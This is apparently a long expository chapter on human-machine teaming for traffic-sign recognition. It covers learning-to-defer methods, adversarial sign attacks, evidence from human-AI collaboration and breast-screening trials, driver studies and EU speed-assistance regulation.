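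With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the best possible rule when asking carries no penalty. Each class output tends towards the probability of that class divided by 1 + P(person right), and the "ask" output towards P(person right) divided by the same number. In the ordinary example, the outputs are 0.15 for stop, 0.33 for the speed limit, 0.03 for yield and 0.49 for asking, so the network asks.

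Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10H with a simulated average person, who was right 95.22 per cent of the time. The baseline estimated the machine's and the person's confidence separately and followed whichever was more confident.

| Method | Team correct | Images the machine decided | Machine correct on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, with predicted human errors as training data | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.20 |
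| Extra class, with deferral trained in a later step | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 |
| Separate confidence estimates | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 |

The best method beat the person alone by about one percentage point and sent almost half the images to the person. The baseline did no better than the person. The top row also implies that the person was right on only about 93 per cent of the images the machine passed to them, so a person's average accuracy overstates how much they help with difficult cases.

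Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a small network specialise in the signs the person reads badly. This is efficient if the person always answers. In a moving car it could be dangerous, because a network that has learned little about the signs people read well is a poor fallback when the person doesn't answer. One of Madras and colleagues' training options avoids this by preventing the deferral decision from influencing the classifier.

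Later researchers refined the 2020 loss to give better-calibrated estimates and allow more general costs. The newest work considers more complicated human partners. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the set of experts to change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts who change over time, such as a remote assistant whose error rates at the end of a long shift may no longer match those in the training data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to the extra-class method when there are several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also considers what advice to give the chosen expert.

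### Deferral on altered and degraded images

All these methods depend on the machine estimating its own chance of error from the image. In the attacked example that estimate is 0.001, so the machine would not refer the image to a person with an error rate of 0.05, even with no penalty for doing so. The combination rule does use the person's answer, although in this example the machine's answer outweighs it.

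Cireşan and colleagues' committee was usually unsure when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold caught nearly all its mistakes. This may not hold for altered signs. Etim and Szefer's classifier misread a merge sign with a leaf on it at a confidence of about 0.97, above the 0.94 threshold that left the committee with one mistake. The networks differ, so this example does not show that the committee would fail in the same way.

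Ordinary degradation can have the same effect. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) tested models on satellite images with increasing distortion, including cloud and motion blur. Normally, if a model leaves out the 10 per cent of images it is least sure about, its accuracy on the rest is higher. As the distortion became more severe, this gain shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models it turned negative, which means the answers they left out were correct more often than their answers overall.

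A learned deferral rule may be even more fragile, because it must also decide when to defer on images unlike those it was trained on. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such rules with five measures of uncertainty, using each system's accuracy on the images it kept. The dataset was 101,442 eye photographs, about 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma. On noisy images, one learned rule consistently deferred cases it would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. Even on normal images, it had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly photographs of diseased eyes, whether or not it could classify them.

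SWAG, the best of the alternatives, runs ten slightly different versions of a network and measures how much their answers vary. It still identified likely mistakes under both blur and noise. Simple softmax confidence worked on normal images but became less reliable with noise. The comparison covers only two learned rules and one medical task, and none of the systems performed acceptably on photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

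Disagreement between networks is a promising signal for a sign reader too, but an attacker can design a pattern that fools many networks at once, and they may then agree on the wrong answer. An attacker can also target the decision whether to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) demonstrates such attacks and proposes a more robust training method.

It would be safer to decide when to ask a human by using information that the attacker's pattern doesn't control, such as a map entry or the behaviour of other traffic. Designers could also send a random sample of confident readings to human reviewers after the drive. If 1 in 1,000 confident readings were wrong, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The review would come too late for the car that misread the sign, but it could reveal a fault before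 many other cars repeated it.

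## Experiments and trials of people and machines judging together

The formulas for combining two judgements assume that the person answers without knowing the machine's answer. Many systems in use instead show the machine's answer to a person, who then decides. Experiments on these two designs, merging and advice, have had very different results.

In merging, the person and the machine judge the image separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. In advice, the person sees the machine's answer before making the final decision. A driver who glances at the speed limit on the dashboard gets advice. A remote assistant who receives only a picture and a list of possible signs takes part in merging. The request from Waymo's car in Austin was somewhere in between, because asking whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals revealed one of the software's candidate answers.

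### Merging separate answers

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested merging human and machine answers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday categories. Each picture had answers from three people, and the researchers trained networks by thirteen methods. On 10,000 test pictures, the three sets of human answers were 81.9 to 82.8 per cent correct, and the networks were 84.5 to 90.0 per cent correct.

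The networks scored this low because they were trained on people's answers, including the mistakes. Networks trained on correct labels get nearly all of these pictures right. The experiment therefore paired people with machines of similar ability, which is when a team has the most to gain.

The networks mostly failed on the same pictures, while people failed on different ones. The published accuracies are enough to calculate error consistency, measured by kappa, for two pairs. Kappa is about 0.10 between a person and a network trained in the standard way, and about 0.56 between that network and the best one.

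People were less accurate overall but did better than the networks on pictures where the networks' confidence was low. As a network's confidence rose, people's accuracy rose only about a tenth as steeply as the network's. However, the networks also did badly on pictures that people took a long time over or disagreed about. These results support asking a person when a network's confidence is low, but give little support for trusting the network when people hesitate.

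Liu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. The team uses the network's answer if the network's confidence is above 0.6, and the person's answer otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the networks. In the last row, the team always picks the right answer if either member gave it.

| Team | Standard network | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 84.96 | 89.95 |
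| With a second network | 87.33 | 91.14 |
| With one person | 90.05 | 92.66 |
| With one person and perfect choice | 95.82 | 97.29 |

Adding a person who was right 82 per cent of the time helped more than adding a second network, even though every network was more accurate than that person. Across the thirteen networks, a person added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points and a second network added 1.1 to 2.4. The rule still achieved less than half of the possible gain. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing results on the test pictures, which may have slightly inflated the reported gains.

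Better training raised the network's score about as much as adding a person did. The standard network scored 90.05 per cent with a person, and the best network scored almost the same alone. Three people voting without a network scored 90.97 per cent. Improving the network is the cheapest of these options for a carmaker, and the case for also adding a person rests on the further 2.7 points this gave the best network.

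Phillips and colleagues found a similar advantage for mixed pairs in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018). Forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 scored the same photographs. The newest network was more accurate than the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that network's gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, so a current network may be so much more accurate than an examiner that averaging no longer helps.

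### Showing the machine's answer to a person

AI advice to people has a much weaker record. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

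Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and machines together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69.

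This is a reason for caution with ordinary, undamaged signs, because the best sign classifiers are more accurate than the average person. A person who can overrule them could add more mistakes than they remove. However, there is a great deal of variation around the average, and none of the results the researchers describe concerns traffic signs.

Two common remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference to how well people and the AI performed together. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that the machine's confidence was the most valuable extra information when merging human and machine judgments. This may be because people have to guess how much weight to give a confidence of 0.8, which a formula can weight correctly every time.

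Some people follow the machine too readily, and others ignore it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), by Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, compared people's use of advice with several mathematical models of teamwork. Participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, with and without an automated aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Their performance with the aid came closest to the least efficient model, in which a person adopts the aid's answer half the time. A team that works this way is no more accurate than the average of its two members, as with the coin toss on the German benchmark.

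According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same image.

### Newer results and the case for feedback

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. This could have been the start of the improvement that might have been expected from better AI.

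Later evidence does not support that reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They had AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone.

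The new analysis leaves out simple classifiers, so it provides little direct evidence about sign readers. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and they call for larger independent checks. Still, the two analyses reached the same main result despite using different methods and studying different machines.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback.

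With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies that also explained the AI's answers (g = 0.3 with feedback, −0.31 without). People can apparently use explanations once they have seen which ones go with wrong answers.

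None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so something else about those ten studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Their objection matters for roads because drivers get poor feedback on sign reading. A driver who accepts a wrong speed limit from the dashboard usually arrives safely and never learns of the mistake. A company could give remote assistants much better feedback by telling them after each shift which answers were wrong.

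Giving the person and the AI separate parts of a task may work better than having the AI advise the person on all of it. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments divided the task this way in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better results where the person and the AI had different sub-tasks, though those experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

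### Breast screening

Breast screening provides the strongest field evidence, and its systems both advise radiologists and divide the work with them. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and they find cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women. The programmes recall a woman for further tests if suspicion remains after the readings and any discussion between radiologists.

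The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by standard double reading or with AI. In the AI group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at the places the software had marked as suspicious.

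The table combines the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women, with later results for the whole trial. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The other final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

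| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled (%), interim | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Readings, interim | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group, yet they found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings are a stricter test of screening, because they include those the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues report 12 per cent fewer of these with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as it had set out to do, but did not establish a decrease.

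MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the scores and marks that the radiologists saw.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to a test of complementarity. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, its radiologists did not see the AI's results. An examination that the AI flagged went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it, so the study merged human and machine judgments in regular practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. These differences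 are small, and accuracy also depends on avoiding false positives.

The PRAIM study covered more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe software that tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before anyone read them. For the 1.5 per cent it rated most suspicious, the software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

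This alert, which the researchers call a safety net, leaves the radiologist's first judgement independent. It appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). These figures depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results each time, but a randomised trial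 such as MASAI doesn't need such a correction. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM's widely quoted 56.7 per cent reduction in reading load was calculated, not measured, for a hypothetical case in which nobody reads the examinations tagged as normal. Many of the extra cancers detected were at a very early stage, and some of these might never have caused harm.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from Denmark's national programme. With AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell, and reading load dropped by a third.

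CoDoC, a system from Google researchers and their partners, applies deferral to the same task. It uses past cases to learn whether the software or the clinicians are more reliable at each AI score, then sends each new case to the more reliable of the two. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on stored British mammograms in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (2023). Compared with double reading, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. No patient's care depended on its decisions, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

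### Applying the screening results to roads

Sorting cases by risk should also work for traffic signs. The MASAI trial concentrated human effort on the tenth of examinations that contained most of the cancers. A company that operates driverless cars could have people review only the signs on which its classifier, its map and successive camera frames disagree.

A second reader is also useful wherever there is time. If one car photographs a doubtful sign, people could check it and correct the map before other cars arrive. Cars with a driver could have a safety net similar to the one in PRAIM. The car could stay silent when it detects a stop sign and warn only if the driver isn't slowing down, which would make the machine the second reader after the driver.

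Radiologists have much more time to decide than a car does. The car in the earlier example has 1.2 seconds before it must brake. In PRAIM, the median reading took 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal and 99 seconds for one that triggered the safety net. At 35 mph, a car travels 250 metres in 16 seconds and about 1.5 kilometres in 99. A radiologist can also put a difficult case aside for discussion.

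In both studies, at least one person looked at every mammogram, including those the software tagged as normal. This is how the radiologists in PRAIM found the 20 cancers the software had missed. If a driverless car refers only doubtful signs to a person, no one checks the others.

That difference becomes more serious when someone is trying to deceive the machine. Nobody in these trials altered the mammograms to produce low risk scores, but an attacker might alter a stop sign so that the machine does not refer it to a human.

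### The shortage of team tests under attack

Researchers have tested machines under attack and people on attacked images, but have rarely tested the two as a team. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 for work on human factors. They selected papers by keyword, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, and checked the remaining candidates by hand. They found nine papers, about 0.1 per cent, that dealt seriously with human factors.

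Of these nine, four were about trust in AI, three about ethical and social questions, and two about how people perceive the altered images. None was about effects on decisions or systems with a person in the loop, the two topics closest to a human-machine team. The search relied on abstracts, so it probably missed papers that report a user study only in the main text, as many attack papers do. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the share would be only about 1 per cent.

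Fan and colleagues add that most studies that do include people test them and the machine separately. Such tests can show that a person still recognises an altered stop sign, but not what that person does after the machine has identified it as a speed limit sign. Their own experiment simulates people with equations, so it doesn't show how real people would respond either.

The general results on advice allow opposite predictions about how well a driver and a car would together recognize an attacked sign. They might do well, because the attack makes the machine less accurate than the person, and combinations in the 2024 analysis did well when the person was the better member. But those participants worked with a machine whose ability stayed roughly the same. The driver and car might do badly, because a driver whose car has read thousands of signs correctly has learned to trust it and gets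 no warning from the dashboard when the car misreads one.

The closest available evidence, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues cited in *Confirmation bias*, is discouraging. People worked with an AI on cases unlike those it had trained on, and the teams did no better than the AI alone, even though a person might be expected to help most with such cases. The study did not test deliberate attacks, which would lower the AI's accuracy much further, so the result may not apply to them.

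An experiment could settle the question without a car. The same people would judge ordinary and attacked signs for about a second each, once on their own and once with the machine's answer on the screen. The researchers could calculate the merged result by combining the machine's answers with those people gave on their own. The attacked signs would have to be rare and come after a long run of correct readings by the machine, because a participant who expects an attack on every tenth sign will check the machine far more carefully than a driver does.

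## Studies of drivers and passengers who check a vehicle's recognition

A driver can correct a car's misreading of a sign only by reading the sign, noticing the car's mistake, and braking in time. Researchers have surveyed drivers about what they think a car can read, and have used simulators to test what drivers do when it fails. Others have designed cars that prompt the person for help, so that he or she doesn't have to discover the problem alone.

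### What drivers believe a car can read

In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate 88 pictures of American road signs. They recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166 after excluding those who had no driving licence, failed an attention check or appeared to be using a bot. The pictures showed 11 types of sign in four conditions: unaltered, with almost invisible attack noise, with a visible attack pattern, and with the pixels scrambled so that neither people nor machines should recognise the sign.

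Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each picture on a scale from 1 to 7. One said that they themselves thought the picture showed, for example, a stop sign, and the other said that current AI technology would classify it as one. Average agreement across both statements was 6.16 for unaltered signs, 6.16 for signs with the faint noise, 6.15 for signs with the visible pattern and 2.54 for scrambled signs. Across all pictures, agreement averaged 5.33 for the statement about themselves and 5.18 for the statement about AI. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it did not vary significantly between conditions. If it was the same in all four, average agreement with the AI statement was about 6.1 for attacked signs.

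Garcia and colleagues conclude that drivers overestimate the AI, because both attacks should make it fail. They base that expectation on earlier publications and report no test of a classifier on their own pictures. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that defeat research models often fail on production cars, so a rating of 6 could be about right for a production car and badly wrong for a research model. Garcia and colleagues did not explain in the survey which "current AI technology" they meant.

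The more reliable finding is that participants rated attacked and clean signs almost identically, even when they could see the attack pattern. But they only gave ratings, and the statement always named the correct sign, so the survey did not measure whether they could recognise the sign. They also answered 176 very similar questions in about 55 minutes, and some may have stopped thinking about each picture.

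An earlier survey, from 2022, gave a slightly different result. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues showed 205 American students one clean and one attacked stop sign. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their own recognition at 4.96 for the clean sign and 4.92 for the attacked one, and the AI's at 4.50 and 4.15. They evidently expected the attack to impair the AI's recognition more than their own, but still thought the AI would probably recognize the sign.

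Students who trusted AI more for driving rated it higher on the attacked sign. Students who said they understood AI well did not rate it significantly lower, so general familiarity with the technology may do little to make drivers aware of this weakness.

### From seeing the sign to taking over

For *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong asked 100 American car owners to imagine supervising an automated car, then showed each of them one of two 11-second videos of a simulated drive. In one, a dirty-looking patch on the road misled the car's lane detection, and the car swerved into an oncoming truck. In the other, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it without crashing.

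Participants wanted to take over in both situations, but more strongly after the video with the crash. They generally did not think an attack had caused either situation. Several thought the patch on the road was ice.

Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Thirteen wrote that it had not stopped or that a human had intervened, so some answers must have been counted in both groups. Only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. When next asked what information would help drivers avoid the stop-sign violation, 25 people seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over.

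Many viewers thus missed both the violation and its cause. The researchers suggest that overshooting a stop sign looked normal because human drivers often do it. They also acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see.

For a master's thesis, *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove at 55 mph, controlling its own steering and speed. Participants knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about attacks. Each person completed four drives of about four minutes, with a different attack in the last minute of each. In one drive, the car ignored a stop sign with stickers like those in the 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

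| Attack | People who noticed it | People who stopped the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light that blocked the view | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stop sign with stickers | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel that went dark repeatedly | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights that changed every two seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Seven of the 15 people who noticed the change to the stop sign stopped, as did three of the five who did not notice it. The groups are too small to compare, but the results make sense because a driver can brake for a stop sign without noticing stickers on it.

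The eight may have expected the car to brake, or seen no need to stop because nobody was crossing. Some may have reacted too late. At the braking rates in the earlier example, a car travelling at 55 mph should start braking about 101 metres before the line to stop comfortably, while an emergency stop takes about 50 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes therefore has about two seconds to react.

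After the drive, Aliebrahimi used a multiple-choice question to measure whether participants had noticed the stickers on the stop sign. One of the four options was "Physical change of stop sign", so some participants may have guessed the answer or recognised it only when they read it. The experiment also had no comparison drive in which the car missed an unaltered stop sign, so it can't show whether the stickers affected how people responded.

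In 2025, Garcia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no quantitative study of whether people detect such manipulations in realistic driving. Aliebrahimi's experiment comes close, and unlike the surveys, it measures behaviour. Half of its 20 participants stopped, but with so small a sample, the true share who would stop under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

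These studies support the view that people can usually read an attacked sign. They give weaker support to the view that people don't know when the machine can't read it, because the surveys assumed that the machine would fail. The driver's habits may matter more for safety than either the ability to read the sign or the ability to predict the machine's failure. A driver who brakes for every stop sign himself doesn't have to judge whether the car has recognized it, but one who is used to the car braking will probably wait for it, and may wait longer the more he trusts it. Teaching drivers to brake whenever the car hasn't slowed by a certain point might therefore help more than teaching them about adversarial examples, though these experiments did not test such a rule.

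### Supervising a car that is usually right

Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* that as automated driving improves, drivers intervene less often and find it harder to intervene quickly and accurately. Drawing on earlier research, they say that people are bad at continuous monitoring. They consider it especially hard to respond when the system has failed to report something.

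A missed stop sign is this kind of error. Suppose a driver passes 100 signs a day and the car misreads one in 10,000. He would encounter a misread sign about once every 100 days, and the roughly 10,000 correct readings in between would lead him to believe that checking is unnecessary.

Simulator experiments can't easily reproduce months of driving without a recognition error. Aliebrahimi's participants faced an attack in every four-minute drive, so they were probably more alert than a driver would be after that long without an error.

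What the driver is doing at the time also matters. Aliebrahimi cites a 2017 simulator study by Clark and colleagues, in which people who took over successfully after the automation failed had been more aware of their surroundings than those who did not, and people with greater awareness also reacted faster. Kuribayashi and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on drivers who were busy with something else at the time of a takeover request, in which mentally demanding activities harmed control of the car more than visually or physically demanding ones. A driver thinking about a work call may therefore respond badly even with his eyes on the road.

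### Asking a passenger to identify a sign

A car that detects its own uncertainty can ask the person a specific question while it keeps driving. This avoids a full takeover, after which people may steer less steadily. In *ORIAS*, Colley, Askari and colleagues (2021) designed such a system for cars at Levels 3 to 5 and tested it in a simulator.

When the car can't identify a sign, it plays a sound and highlights the sign in a live camera image on the central touchscreen. In one version, the person chooses what the sign is, such as a 30 km/h limit. In the other, the person chooses what the car should do, such as slow down. Both versions offer suggested answers, an option to dismiss the sign, and an "other" option that lets the person describe it by voice. The person can also brake and take over.

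The design allows ten seconds for an answer. The researchers assumed the car travels at 50 km/h and detects the sign from 100 metres. The car keeps its speed for 4.4 seconds, then brakes gently for 5.6 seconds and stops at the sign if it still has no answer.

Twenty people aged 21 to 29 tried both versions with the same eight signs. The table gives their average results.

| Measure | Naming the sign | Choosing the action |
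|---|---|---|
| Time to answer (seconds) | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Correct answers out of 8, strict scoring | 6.75 | 4.50 |
| Correct answers out of 8, if dismissing an irrelevant sign counts | 7.30 | 6.80 |
| Mental workload (20-point scale) | 7.25 | 10.35 |
| Overall workload (20-point scale) | 5.73 | 7.45 |

Naming the sign was more accurate and took less mental effort than choosing an action. Choosing an action may take more effort because the person has to judge the situation as well as read the sign. The difference in time was not statistically significant, and the difference in overall workload narrowly missed significance. Choosing an action was faster for one yellow sign that did not apply to cars, probably because people could see that the sign was irrelevant without working out exactly which one it was. People took over from the car in only four of 320 requests.

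On average, participants answered after the car had started to brake. At the planned rate of braking, a car at 50 km/h would have slowed to about 37 km/h by the time a person named the sign, and to about 32 km/h by the time a person chose an action. One participant said the slowing felt like pressure to decide. The simulation had no other traffic, so participants did not have to worry about a car close behind.

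Six seconds is also about five times the 1.2 seconds available in the earlier example. The ten-second design depends on detecting the sign from much farther away, and the researchers acknowledge that bends, buildings and high speeds could leave too little time.

The tests were also favourable in that the correct sign was always among the options when people named signs. They still got about 9 per cent wrong under the more generous scoring. The car could use a plausibility check to reject some wrong answers, such as a 100 km/h limit in a town, but an answer of 50 for a 30 sign would probably pass.

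People may also answer from the screen alone. In an earlier version by Walch and colleagues, which showed a still picture of the unidentified object, 25 of 28 participants said they had looked only at the screen. They did badly when the answer depended on the surroundings, as with traffic lights. Colley and colleagues replaced the still picture with live video to reduce this problem, but their experiment did not compare the two.

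### Asking a driver to rule out a false alarm

Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the driver an even narrower job, which never includes finding a danger that the car has overlooked. Their car treats any pedestrian whose intentions are unclear as about to cross, and it brakes unless the driver corrects it. If the driver does nothing, the car stops, which causes a delay but protects the pedestrian.

Eighteen people tested the idea in a simulator while playing Tetris on a phone. An alarm sounded six seconds before the car would begin to brake, and the participant then decided whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. In two of the four methods, the participant pressed the accelerator to keep the car moving, and one of these methods also displayed what the car had recognised. In the other two, the participant changed the car's prediction by pressing a button on the steering wheel or touching the pedestrian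 on a screen.

| Method | Correct (%) | Needless stops for a standing pedestrian | Failures to stop for a crossing pedestrian | Average preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, no display | 89 | 7 of 53 | 4 of 54 | 3.50 |
| Accelerator, with display | 87 | 10 of 57 | 6 of 54 | 3.06 |
| Button | 79 | 14 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 1.61 |
| Touchscreen | 91 | 5 of 53 | 4 of 53 | 1.83 |

Participants rated both the button and the touchscreen as less work overall than the accelerator without a display. The time between the alarm and the first response did not differ significantly between methods. But corrections took much less time with the button or touchscreen than with the accelerator, which drivers had to keep pressing until they had passed the pedestrian.

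Participants liked the button best, although it was the least accurate method. With the button, they had to look at the display to see which pedestrian the car was indicating, then use a separate control, which may have divided their attention. Designers who choose an interface based on user preference could therefore pick a less accurate one.

Even with the touchscreen, the car failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian in about one case in 13. The experiment left out the separate emergency braking that a real car would need to prevent a collision. Some participants found it hard to judge the simulated pedestrians' intentions, so the error rate may not apply to real pedestrians. It is also a poor guide to errors with signs, which are usually easier to read than intentions.

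The same default could still work for signs if the car began to slow for a doubtful stop sign and asked the driver only whether it may continue. Giving six seconds' warning would be difficult. At 50 km/h, the car covered about 83 metres in six seconds, and it began braking 50 metres before the pedestrian, so it had to select the pedestrian for a request from about 133 metres away. A small sign is hard to read at that distance, and the researchers doubt that current sensors always allow six seconds.

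Neither system helps when the car is confident in a wrong reading, because the car then sends no request. A display of the signs the car has recognised might help, because the driver can compare it with the road. A driver approaching a stop sign could notice that the dashboard shows a speed limit instead and brake, but would get no such cue if the car had missed the sign. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 20 of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video wanted the car to point out the stop sign.

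## Records from speed assistance and driverless taxis on public roads

Some cars in Europe already display the signs they have recognised, at least for speed limits. Schwarzer notes in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that cars first registered in the European Union since 7 July 2024 must have Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA). The system works out the speed limit and responds if the driver exceeds it. A driverless taxi has no driver to correct it, but its software can send a question to a remote assistant. Both technologies have produced public records of errors in ordinary traffic, which simulator studies cannot provide.

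### What the European rule requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* lets carmakers' speed assistance systems determine the speed limit from road signs, signals from road infrastructure, an electronic map, or a combination of these. On a test drive on public roads, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance. It must also have the correct limit for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each of urban roads, rural roads and motorways.

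A separate requirement says the system must determine the new limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign, which at 50 km/h is 28 metres beyond it. This also applies to signs that only imply a limit, such as one with the old number struck through. A stop sign would be useless after such a delay, but with a speed limit the car only drives at the wrong speed for a moment, so there is more time for a second reading than with most signs.

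These requirements apply only to signs in good condition. The regulation excludes signs that are significantly faded, bent or vandalized, or partly covered by leaves, snow or dirt. It also excludes fog, heavy rain, snowfall and blinding sunlight. A car can therefore meet the requirements without ever reading an altered sign correctly.

If the system cannot determine a limit, it must alert the driver with a dedicated signal. It may also show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it. This is a useful way to pass a doubtful reading to the driver, who can look for the next sign while the car keeps moving.

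Carmakers can choose between warning the driver and limiting the speed. For a warning, a symbol flashes within 1.5 seconds, followed by a sound or a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal. The delay before this second stage depends on how far the car is over the limit, and is three seconds at 30 per cent over and five seconds at 10 per cent. The sound may last no longer than five seconds, to avoid annoying the driver. Carmakers may also use a stiffer pedal alone as the warning. To limit the speed, the car reduces engine power, which the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder.

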